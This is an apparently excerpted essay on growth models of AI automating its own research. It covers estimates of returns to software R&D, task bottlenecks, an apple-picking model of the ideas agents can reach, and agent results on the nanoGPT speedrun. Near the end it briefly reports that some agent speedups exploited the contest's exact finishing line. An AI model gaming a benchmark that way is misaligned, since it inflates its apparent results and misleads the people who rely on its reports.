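Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on an estimate of how fast software advances currently improve the efficiency of AI training. The next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and the first nine take 17 months altogether. By then a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

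The calculation assumes full automation from the start and ignores any shortage of computing power for experiments or of data. It also requires r to stay at 1.4 while software becomes about 370 times as good on the same hardware. If the equation went on holding, the singularity would come only two months later, at 19 months. (Whether anything could come close to it is a separate matter.)

The 17-month estimate is also much less certain than r, because the speed of the acceleration depends on λ−β, not λ/β. If r stays the same but λ is 0.6, as in the running example, then β is 0.43, λ−β shrinks from 0.39 to 0.17, and the tenfold speed-up takes 37 months instead of 17.

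Historical data can hardly distinguish these two cases, because steady trends reveal only the ratio of λ to β. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each area, so their separate values of λ and β probably depend heavily on their starting assumptions. A λ of 1.40 is also unusual. It means doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. The evidence therefore supports the prediction of acceleration better than it supports the predicted date.

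### Estimates of r for software

Erdil and colleagues began with the US economy. Dividing productivity growth by the growth of research effort gave them an r of 0.27, close to the earlier figure from Bloom and colleagues' data. They also used a more careful method, adding random fluctuations to the idea production function and searching for the values of λ and β that made the actual history most likely. This gave an r of about 0.25.

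The same exercise showed that research effort and productivity rose together so smoothly that 67 years of data carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent data points would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Their estimate of r is therefore useful only to someone who has other reasons to believe that the measured research effort drives productivity.

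Software might be easier, because researchers can sometimes measure its efficiency directly. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program that has been updated constantly since 2013. Its developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds, and Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes, which mixes labour with machines because tests use computing power. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, they estimate r for Stockfish at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold of 1, but the true value could plausibly be slightly above it.

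In four other fields they had only one average rate of progress each, and they measured effort by the number of different authors publishing relevant papers. They started from a wide range of possible parameter values and used that single observation to narrow it down. Eth and Davidson list the central results:

| Field | What improved | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
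| Chess (Stockfish) | Computing time for a given playing strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | Efficiency of solving problems | Authors | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Computing power needed for training | Authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Data needed for training | Authors | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (testing whether a logical formula can be true) | Efficiency of solving problems | Authors | 3.5 |

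None of the four estimates above 1 is statistically distinguishable from 1. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision because it is the closest to today's leading AI systems, which also rely on deep learning. The chess program's search methods mostly do not. Both choices are sensible, but they lead to estimates of r on opposite sides of 1.

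Ho and Whitfill later produced estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, the systems behind chatbots. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.2, is entirely above the threshold of 1, while the other two, 0.73 to 2.1 and 0.38 to 2.7, extend below it. This is some evidence for an r above 1 in the field that matters most, but it isn't independent of the earlier estimates, because Ho worked on both sets and both measure effort by counting published research.

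Eth and Davidson think the true value of r is probably higher than these numbers, and their best guess is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. Most of the estimates cover training efficiency and leave out what developers do to a model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Anthropic once informally estimated that such work improved its models each year as much as tripling their training computing power would, slightly more than the 2.8-fold gain it attributed to better training algorithms. If that estimate is right, counting both would about double r. Eth and Davidson allow for up to another doubling because new capabilities have done more to make AI useful than cheaper versions of old ones have.

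The first of these adjustments is probably too generous. Work on models after training is a young field, and the number of people in it has probably grown very quickly. If the estimate counts the gains from that work as output, it should also count the researchers as effort, and faster growth in effort lowers r. The second adjustment isn't based on any measurement. Epoch AI is more cautious. It finds an r above 1 very plausible but doesn't regard its results as strong evidence that software alone could produce a singularity.

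### What could be wrong with the estimates

Ho and Whitfill have themselves criticized the data and the equation, and Chan and colleagues repeat several of their doubts. One is about who counts as a researcher. Language models depend on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and came from computer vision. A count of people who publish on language therefore misses some of the people who improved language models, but counting everyone in AI would include many whose work had nothing to do with language models.

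The choice of which researchers to count affects r only through the count's growth rate, but this can be enough to move r across the threshold. Suppose software efficiency doubles twice a year. If the number of researchers doubles once a year, r is 2. If a narrower count of specialists doubles two and a half times a year, r is 0.8. Erdil and colleagues point out that in new fields narrow counts often grow much faster than broad ones, because they start from almost nothing.

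The measures of progress are no better. Software efficiency depends on scale, because an innovation can save a lot of computing power in a large system and hardly any in a small one. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which has a large advantage when developers train with a lot of computing power and a relatively small one when they don't. All the estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. In that case, r would be lower on fixed hardware.

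The estimates may also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. L = C × A depends on how efficiently AI researchers run, while most of the AI estimates measure how efficiently they are trained. The two may improve together. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis of image recognition in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months and the efficiency of running the trained system doubled every 15. But developers usually use more efficient training to make a more capable model, rather than to make the same model with less compute, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable model is worth.

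Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. The value r must exceed for growth to accelerate depends on this assumption. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth one and a half doublings of researchers, growth would accelerate with any r above two-thirds, and even the chess estimate would be high enough. If it were worth only half a doubling, r would have to exceed 2, and most of the central estimates would fall short. One argument for the higher figure is that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one brilliant one, but no measurement supports it.

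Even a perfect estimate of r would come from conditions very unlike those in which AI researchers improve themselves. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, a single leading AI company could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people, so this would be about a thousandfold increase. With λ at 1.40, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress 16,000 times as fast. A doubling that now takes 4.5 months would then take about 12 minutes, or about two days if λ were 0.6.

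The 12-minute figure is implausible, and Chan and colleagues leave this jump out of their calculation. With enough researchers, the equation allows any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short. Real researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and wait for experiments to finish. They also need computing power for those experiments, which the equation leaves out. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to account for it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but two versions of their model gave divergent results.

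Several of these problems could bias the estimates of r in either direction, so the true value is not necessarily lower. But the problems do make the published intervals too narrow, because those intervals account for random variation in the data and not for counting the wrong people or using the wrong equation.

### Several fields at once

So far AI systems have improved only their own software. They could also design better chips, which would run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. The paper finds that growth becomes super-exponential if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome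 diminishing returns.

Suppose, for example, that r is 0.75 for software and 0.4 for chips, and that AI systems do all the research in both fields. If each field relied only on its own improvements, its growth would fade. But doubling the number of AI researchers produces 0.75 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of chip efficiency. Together, these gains increase the number of AI researchers that a given budget can run by 1.15 doublings. Growth accelerates because each doubling of researchers leads to more than one further doubling. When all fields share the same AI workforce, the condition for accelerating growth is that their values of r add up to more than 1.

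When fields depend on one another unequally, a table can show whether growth accelerates. It lists, for each pair of fields, how many doublings of the second eventually follow from one doubling of the first. Some mix of improvements leads to a further round in the same proportions, only larger or smaller. The factor by which the mix grows or shrinks is the table's largest eigenvalue, and growth accelerates if it is greater than 1. In the example, 0.75 doublings of software and 0.4 of chips lead to a further 0.86 and 0.46, so the eigenvalue is 1.15.

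Growth can accelerate even if progress in a field doesn't help that field's own research. Suppose better software helped only chip research and better chips helped only software research. If one doubling of software led to 1.5 doublings of chip efficiency, and each doubling of chip efficiency led to 0.8 doublings of software, then one doubling of software would lead to another 1.2 (1.5 × 0.8), and growth would accelerate.

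The economic loop works the same way. If higher output lets the economy buy more computers, the extra computers add to the doublings that come back each round. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, r + d > 1, is an example, where r is the contribution of ideas and d is the contribution of machines and buildings.

This means that even if r for software is below 1, a little automation elsewhere can bring the total to 1. Suppose machines do so little chip research that doubling the number of AI researchers raises total effort there by only 0.05 doublings. If r for chips is 5, as Bloom and colleagues' data on Moore's law imply, that still produces 0.25 doublings of chip efficiency. Adding 0.75 from software brings the total to 1. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 7 for computing hardware over the longer run, which would bring the total to 1.1. They warn that such figures may be too high,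 because they credit research with gains that came from larger factories and more experienced workers.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI fully automated software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reached a singularity within six years. Full automation of software research is a demanding assumption, as is the assumption that relationships from a period of human research would still hold after it. The 5% assumption is not. Some tasks will be harder to automate than others, but these bottlenecks do not overturn the result in the model as long as automation advances fast enough.

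## What happens while people still do part of the research?

In the self-improving regime, AI systems do all the research, but real laboratories automate it piecemeal. Machines already search the literature, sequence genomes and solve equations, while scientists do everything else. Aghion and colleagues therefore treat research as a large number of tasks. Machines can do a fraction m of them, and people have to do the rest.

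L in the idea production function is then no longer a headcount, because it combines the work done on all the tasks. Let H be the number of human researchers and M the amount of AI labour, measured in human equivalents. On fixed hardware M equals C × A, as before. If people and machines each spread themselves evenly over their own tasks, research effort is

L = [m^(1/σ) M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−m)^(1/σ) H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

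Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. The formula applies as long as machines supply more work per task than people do. If machines supply less, automating another task only spreads them more thinly, and that task is better left to people.

### How easily one task replaces another

When σ is above 1, plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. With σ at 2 and only 10% of tasks automated, L approaches a tenth of M as AI labour grows, and the human contribution becomes negligible. Growth eventually behaves as it does under full automation, accelerating if r is above 1 and fading if it is below. Aghion and colleagues find this case unnatural, because it means human researchers were never necessary. Adding more of the existing machines would be enough for explosive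 growth, without automating any more tasks.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula simplifies (apart from a constant) to

L = M^s × H^(1−s)

where s is AI's share of the tasks, written with a different letter because it is also AI's share of research costs, however many machines there are. Putting C × A in place of M gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(sλ−β)

with the hardware and the number of people fixed. Each doubling of A still doubles AI labour, but that now raises research effort by only s doublings. Growth accelerates if sλ exceeds β, which means that s has to exceed 1/r. In the running example with r = 1.5, the line is at s = 2/3, so self-improvement can take off while people still do almost a third of the tasks. With r = 0.75, s would have to exceed 4/3, which is impossible.

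Below the line, partial automation can raise or lower long-run growth. Suppose AI does half the tasks on fixed hardware and the number of human researchers grows 4% a year. The growth rate of A, g, then settles where sλg + (1−s)λ × 4% = βg. With r = 1.5, A grows 12% a year, compared with 6% without automation. With r = 0.75, it grows 2.4% instead of 3%, because half the work now depends on software that improves more slowly than the workforce grows. Aghion and colleagues find that automation raises long-run growth when σ is 1, but in their model the economy also keeps building machines. If hardware also grew 4% a year, growth with r = 0.75 would rise to 4.8%.

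Society might also use some of its output to buy the machines. The earlier condition r + d > 1 then becomes s × r + d > 1. If machines did half the research tasks and half the work of making goods, any r above 1 would be enough for a singularity, even though people would still be essential to both.

Now suppose that tasks cannot replace one another at all (σ = 0). A laboratory has 100 researchers and ten equally demanding tasks, with ten people on each, and every project needs all ten tasks. Machines take over nine of them, and the 90 people who used to do those move to the tenth. That task now has 100 people instead of ten, so the laboratory finishes ten times as many projects. In general, H people concentrate on a fraction 1−m of the tasks, and research effort rises at most by a factor of

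1/(1−m)

Automating 90% of the work gives at most a tenfold gain, and automating 99% at most a hundredfold. If AI does nine of a laboratory's ten tasks and 100 people do the tenth, reaching the tenfold limit takes the equivalent of only 100 AI researchers on each of the nine, or 900 altogether. Adding more would not increase the gain, because the 100 people could not do their task any faster.

As long as m stays at 90% and the number of people is constant, the tenfold rise in effort causes a temporary jump in growth, just as ten times as many robots of fixed ability would.

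Between these extremes the ceiling is higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives this ceiling for any σ below 1 by letting M go to infinity in the formula for L. The exponent on M is negative, so the machine term vanishes, leaving H/(1−m)^(1/(1−σ)). The table gives the largest possible multiple of the original research effort.

| Tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
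|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

The last column uses Tadepalli's central value, which comes from an Epoch AI model of automation. Research effort cannot exceed total labour, H + M, so the large numbers also require very many AI researchers. Even so, the same 90% could mean a gain of tenfold or several hundredfold, depending on a parameter that is hard to measure.

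### Benjamin Jones on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given problem. Benjamin Jones (2025) worked out an answer in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. (He also wrote the paper on automating research with Aghion and Charles Jones, whose work on semi-endogenous growth came up earlier.) His model describes a laboratory or firm that divides a fixed research budget between people and machines, taking wages and machine prices as given. The research could aim to improve anything from cancer survival to the efficiency of solar cells.

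When machines become slightly more productive at the research tasks they already do, progress speeds up by the percentage improvement times their share of research spending. Official statistics put labour at about two-thirds of that spending, which leaves at most about a third for machines, so a 1% improvement speeds up progress by at most about a third of a per cent. The return shrinks as machines get better, because laboratories then spend a smaller share of their budgets on them.

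For large improvements, Jones mostly uses a σ of 0.5. Research then behaves as if each task added its own delay to a total. Machine tasks, at a third of spending, account for a third of that total. If machines became infinitely good at them, that third would disappear and progress would be 1.5 times as fast. The money that went to machines could then pay for 1.5 times as much human work, which would raise the overall speedup to a factor of 2.25.

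| Change in the machines | Rate of progress per research dollar |
|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at everything machines now do | 2.25 times |
| Infinitely productive at half of it, with telescopes, buildings and other equipment unchanged | 1.44 times |
| No more productive, but able to do every human task as well | 2.25 times |
| Infinitely productive, and able to do 25% of the human tasks | 4 times |
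| Infinitely productive, and able to do 90% of the human tasks | 225 times |

All but the first two rows assume that machines start with half of the tasks. Jones then asks what it would take to speed up progress tenfold, roughly the jump in growth that came with the Industrial Revolution. However intelligent the machines were, they would have to take over about half of the tasks that people now do. They would also have to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines if they took over 60% of the human tasks, but only about ten times as productive if they took over 80%. Even millions of cheap, genius-level AIs in a data centre would not bring a tenfold speed-up if most of the human work could not be done on a computer.

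He expects the answer to vary a lot by field. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so superhuman AI could speed them up enormously, whereas drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments.

These multiples compare the rate of progress immediately before and after a change in the machines. Jones treats improvements in AI as coming from outside the model, so faster research doesn't lead to better machines. That is reasonable for cancer research, but for research on AI itself, the table includes only the first speedup and omits any further speedups from the better AI that the research produces.

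### When the automated share keeps rising

The 1/(1−m) ceiling stays fixed only if m stays fixed. Aghion and colleagues consider what happens if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. If tasks are strict complements and the number of people is constant, the number of people per remaining task rises at that rate. If machines take over 4% a year, research effort grows 4% a year, as if the number of researchers were growing at that rate, and A grows 6% a year with r = 1.5. When σ is above zero, research effort grows faster, at 4%/(1−σ) a year.

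This can go on for a very long time without visibly changing growth. Suppose the laboratory starts with as much AI labour as human labour and its hardware never grows. After a century, people do less than 2% of the tasks, and each of those tasks gets 55 times as much human labour as at the start. A and AI labour have both grown about 400-fold, but human labour still determines the growth rate, which remains 6%.

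If machines now learn to do the last 2%, research effort jumps from 55 times its original level to about 400 times. Growth in A jumps from 6% to about 20% and starts to accelerate, and the equation reaches a singularity 25 years later. Growth had been steady for a hundred years while 98% of the work was automated, so an observer could not have predicted this change from the growth rate.

With r = 0.75, the same rate of automation fails for a different reason. A would have to grow 3% a year, so AI labour would also grow 3% a year, but the work needed from it would grow faster. After about 32 years there would be too little AI labour to do that work, so automating more tasks would stop helping and growth would fade.

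New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* concludes from Aghion and colleagues' work that growth accelerates rapidly only if automation is complete. That is right if automation proceeds at a steady rate, but better AI probably takes over tasks faster. Tadepalli models this by making the human share of tasks depend on A. If the share is proportional to A^(−μ), the ceiling with strict complements rises in proportion to A^μ, and growth at the ceiling is proportional to A^(μλ−β), so growth accelerates only if μ exceeds 1/r. With r = 1.5, each doubling of A has to eliminate more than 37% of the remaining human tasks (21% if σ is 0.5). During the century of steady growth, A doubled every 11.6 years and the human tasks shrank by 37% in that time, which is exactly the threshold.

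Growth also needs enough AI labour, which on fixed hardware still requires r to exceed 1. Tadepalli shows that meeting one of the two conditions by a wide margin does not make up for missing the other. If both hold, growth accelerates to a singularity even though people always do some of the research.

He then estimated both. His main measure of efficiency is how quickly the computing power needed to run an AI model has fallen, for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. This is closer to the efficiency that matters for the loop than training efficiency, which most earlier estimates of r used. When he pools it with three estimates based on training, he finds that efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

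To estimate the automated share, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The tests measure how long a task can be, in the time it takes a skilled person, before AI models fail half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in the tests, he calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that still required people. After removing the part of the trend that came from bigger computers, he finds that each doubling of research effort raises the human ceiling by 3.45 doublings, well above the one doubling that acceleration requires. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold 49% of the time, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of cases.

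The 3.45 figure is uncertain. It relies on the lengths of 96 tasks that METR chose, and nobody has published a full list of the tasks in AI research to compare them with. According to Tadepalli, researchers at Anthropic have sorted the company's model development into 378 kinds of task, but released only totals. If tasks are strict complements, the figure falls to about 1.3. If each doubling of task length also opens up only 30% of the remaining work, the low end of his range, it falls to about 0.5 and human tasks hold growth back. His conclusion that efficiency is the tighter constraint therefore depends on people being fairly easy to work around.

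Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model a whole economy in which research and production both automate gradually, and find that growth takes longer to explode. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates for decades. But even if every industry improved as fast as computing has, incomes in their model would not explode until about 2060, when the last human tasks disappear. They base the pace of automation on the historical record. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with this approach, because past machines each took over a narrow set of tasks and left many others for later, while AI that could learn almost any job might take over much of what remains at once.

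### Can people and laboratories get around the limit?

There is plenty of historical evidence for bottlenecks. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become more than 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while economic growth has not accelerated. Benjamin Jones says his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix from his research that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

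But these machines took over only a small part of research, and when m is small, even a fairly high σ gives only a small gain. With 10% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 1.1 if σ is zero and 1.3 if it is 0.61. The examples are therefore good evidence that tasks are complements, but weak evidence about what would happen with 90% automated, where the two ceilings are 10 and 370.

Direct estimates of σ do not settle the question either. Benjamin Jones and a colleague estimated σ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about 0.5, which is why Jones uses that number. But they compared teams of different people, so they measured how strong and weak collaborators combine. The result may not apply to a team in which one member is a machine that works a thousand times as fast. Tadepalli tries values from zero to 0.83 in his simulations, but the published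 estimates he cites of how easily computing power replaces research labour range from no substitution to a σ above 1.

The gain also depends on whether people can move to the tasks that remain. In the laboratory with ten tasks, the tenfold gain came entirely from 90 people changing jobs. If they could not do the tenth task, only the original ten people would work on it, and the laboratory would finish no more projects than before. A programmer whose work has been automated may not be good at choosing research directions, so the early gains could fall well short of 1/(1−m). Over several years this limit should loosen as researchers retrain, newcomers choose the scarce specialities, and laboratories pay more for them.

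Laboratories can also change how they work. A human researcher who has time to test only one idea in a hundred needs good judgment to pick it. If machines can test all hundred, that judgment matters much less, although the tests may need a lot of computing power. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by letting people invent new procedures for old tasks, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a satellite-guided tractor. They also note that σ understates how easily machines replace people overall, because it describes a fixed division of tasks between people and machines, and firms keep changing that division.

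Reorganising research around new tools can create human work as well. In a published comment on Benjamin Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall observes that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while the share of important tasks done by people stayed high. With AI, the obvious new task for people is checking its work. For this reason, Jones thinks AI systems that can verify their own results could be critical. If checking a result takes people a tenth of the time they once needed to produce it, the gain is at most tenfold, even when machines do everything else.

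## What if machines can find only the easier ideas?

All the models so far describe the state of knowledge with one number, A. A small adjustment and a deep insight that raise A by the same amount therefore leave researchers in the same position. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) drop this assumption in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. By the time they wrote, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had begun to improve algorithms that experts had worked on for years, but had not replaced the experts. That doesn't fit a model in which AI only makes people faster, or one in which each AI system is as good as a human researcher.

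In the apple-picking model, an algorithm is a tree and each possible improvement is an apple. People can reach every apple. A robot picks faster for the same money, but only below a height z. The low apples are the improvements a robot can find, which are not always the ones people find easy.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them within a robot's reach. If people pick 25, searching evenly over the whole tree, they take 10 low apples and 15 high ones, leaving 30 low apples. If robots pick 25, they take only low ones, leaving 15 low apples. The algorithm is equally good in both cases, so A is the same, but another robot would find apples twice as fast on the tree that people picked.

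### Robots first, then people

Let x be spending on people and y be spending on robots, in units chosen so that one unit lets people pick about 63% of the apples still on the tree. If robots pick q times as fast per dollar, the share of apples remaining is

z e^(−x−qy) + (1−z) e^(−x)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and the robot can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Apples are spread evenly here, so z is also the share within the robot's reach. The table shows the share picked when z is 0.4 and q is 5.

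| Total spending | People only | Robots only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.196 | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.44 | 36% | 36% | 41% |
| 1 | 63% | 40% | 66% |
| 2 | 86% | 40% | 88% |

Robots on their own start fast and then get stuck at 40%. People overtake them at 0.44 units of spending, but it pays to switch to people well before that, because the next dollar should go to whoever will find more apples with it. On a tree of 100, robots pick at a rate of five times the number of low apples left, while people pick at a rate equal to the number of all apples left. With 60 high apples untouched, the two rates are equal when 15 low apples remain, since 5 × 15 = 15 + 60. Robots get there after 0.196 units of spending, having picked a quarter of the tree, and from then on people are the better buy. In general, robots should get the first

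(1/q) × ln[z(q−1)/(1−z)]

units, provided that zq is above 1. If it is below 1, the robots are not worth using at all.

People would have needed 0.288 units to pick the same quarter of the tree, so robots that work five times as fast provide a one-time saving of only 0.09 units.

### Why a new model brings a jump

After the switch, each unit of spending on people removes 63% of the remaining apples, the same share as before robots were used. Cunningham and Shetty connect this to the idea production function, in which A rises with accumulated research effort raised to the power 1/β. In the example, the robots' work counts as an extra 0.288 units of human research and can never count as more than 0.51 units, however long they run. A lab therefore cannot get twice the benefit by running the same agent twice.

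That addition matters less in a field where people have already done more research. With β at 0.4, an extra 0.288 units of research raises A by 88% if people have already done one unit, but by only 7% if they have done ten.

When a later model can find harder ideas, another batch of discoveries becomes possible and progress jumps again. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother, because developers release models often and human discoveries open up new work for agents. A rapid series of jumps could also amount to faster growth, but only as long as new models can find harder ideas than earlier ones could.

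The result assumes that people search the whole tree, including the branches that robots have already cleared. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that real researchers can direct their attention, but are unsure how much difference this would make. The difference could be large. If people searched only the upper 60% of the tree and found each apple there 1/0.6 times as fast, their progress would be permanently 1.67 times as fast, which equals the 1/(1−m) gain from automating 40% of research tasks. A jump with no lasting speed-up is therefore the pessimistic case, in which nobody can tell beforehand which ideas a machine would have found.

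Cunningham and colleagues describe a different way for progress to stall, which they call a "growth spurt". Suppose training an AI system requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it cut that process's computing to zero, the total would only halve. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

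### When the robot grows

So far the robot's reach has been fixed. In research on AI itself, the apples are improvements to AI, so picking them can make the next robot taller. Cunningham and Shetty assume that each generation of robots picks everything within its reach. People have picked a share h of the apples above that, up to their own maximum height, which is set to 1. The total harvest is

F(z) + h × [F(1) − F(z)]

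where F(z) is the number of apples below height z. The next generation's reach is k times the harvest, after subtracting the minimum number of apples needed to build any useful robot. (This is the counterpart of the standard loop, in which r has to exceed 1.) They conclude that, with human effort held fixed, progress sustains itself if and only if k times the density of apples at the robot's height is greater than 1.

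Differentiating their harvest equation gives a stricter condition. When a robot grows slightly taller, it can reach more apples, but people have already picked a share h of them. Only the rest add to the harvest. As long as the robot's reach is below the human level, the condition is therefore

k × density × (1−h) > 1

Above that level nobody has picked anything, and the original condition is correct.

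Suppose k times the density is 1.5 everywhere and people have picked 60% of the apples above the robot's reach. The original condition holds, but the corrected value is 0.6. An initial gain of 0.1 in reach leads to further gains of 0.06, 0.036 and so on, for a total of 0.25 including the first. A robot that started at a height of 0.5 would stop at 0.75, short of the human level of 1. If something else raised its reach above 1, a gain of 0.1 would lead to gains of 0.15 and 0.225, and its reach would keep growing.

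This means that self-improvement is hardest to start in fields where people have already done a lot of research, and easiest where they have left many ideas untried. The loop can also go from fading to growing when robots reach human level, even if k and the density stay the same. Measurements taken before then could make the loop look too weak, or too strong, since nobody knows how many ideas lie beyond human reach. In the meantime, human research adds to the discoveries that make robots able to reach harder ideas, but it also leaves fewer ideas for them to find.

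Even when the condition holds, growth need not be super-exponential. With a constant density, each gain in reach is a fixed multiple of the last, which gives roughly exponential growth from one generation to the next. Cunningham and Shetty call their dynamic model a proof of concept, and they have no estimates of k or the density. They suggest that low apples may be plentiful among new prompts and tools for a model, which developers can test cheaply, so agents can try many of them. Testing whether a new training method works at full scale, by contrast, can take an expensive training run.

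### How deep are the ideas that agents find?

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence consists mostly of real but modest improvements. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an agent adjust the training code for a small language model. Over about two days it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%. Karpathy had missed them when he tuned the code himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the better versions, made a key piece of code for training the company's Gemini models 23% faster. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

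The nanoGPT speedrun allows a closer comparison with people. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) classified every record by how deep its idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or adapting a known technique, together produced about a 21-fold speed-up, which leaves a further factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ones.

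By that count, most of the ideas are shallow, but many of the records they produced depended on deep work that somebody had done elsewhere. For example, one contributor gained 30% largely by switching to a newly released software library. Robots that could make only shallow changes would run short of improvements if people stopped inventing things for them to import.

Four of the records credit an AI system. Cunningham and Shetty put the gains from two of them at 1.2% and 0.9%. By comparison, Muon, a training method that a person invented for the speedrun, cut the time by 21%. METR rates all four as shallow to moderate, but warns that they look much like a random sample of recent human records. Four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

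Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a ceiling. The company, which builds tools for training AI, ran two agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent needed 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. It beat the record by combining and tuning published methods. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

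A robot's reach can grow a long way through better experiments alone. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked without internet access from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record is now 2,600. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 closed 8% of that gap, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 closed 82%. No run produced a fundamentally new method. Most models had similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully, went back to ideas that had failed earlier, and tried pairs of changes that helped only when combined.

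### Putting a price on the ceiling

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure based partly on the apple-picking model. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. In the example tree, the horizon is 0.44 units.

To estimate how much human work a speed-up takes, METR interviewed two leading speedrun contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then started six models from record 78, each with a budget of up to $10,000 to cover the model and its experiments. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 was noise, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.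 The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of those gains, because some changes exploited the exact finishing line.

For comparison, METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000. The horizon also overstates an agent's value, since a sensible lab would switch to people before reaching it. In the example tree, the horizon is 0.44 units, but the saving is only 0.09 units.

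The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% gain is assumed to cost people. If it costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs, which METR blames on an inefficient setup. Record 78 also already included some improvements by agents, so according to the model there were fewer easy improvements left to find. The test left out Fable 5 and other models released around the same time, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

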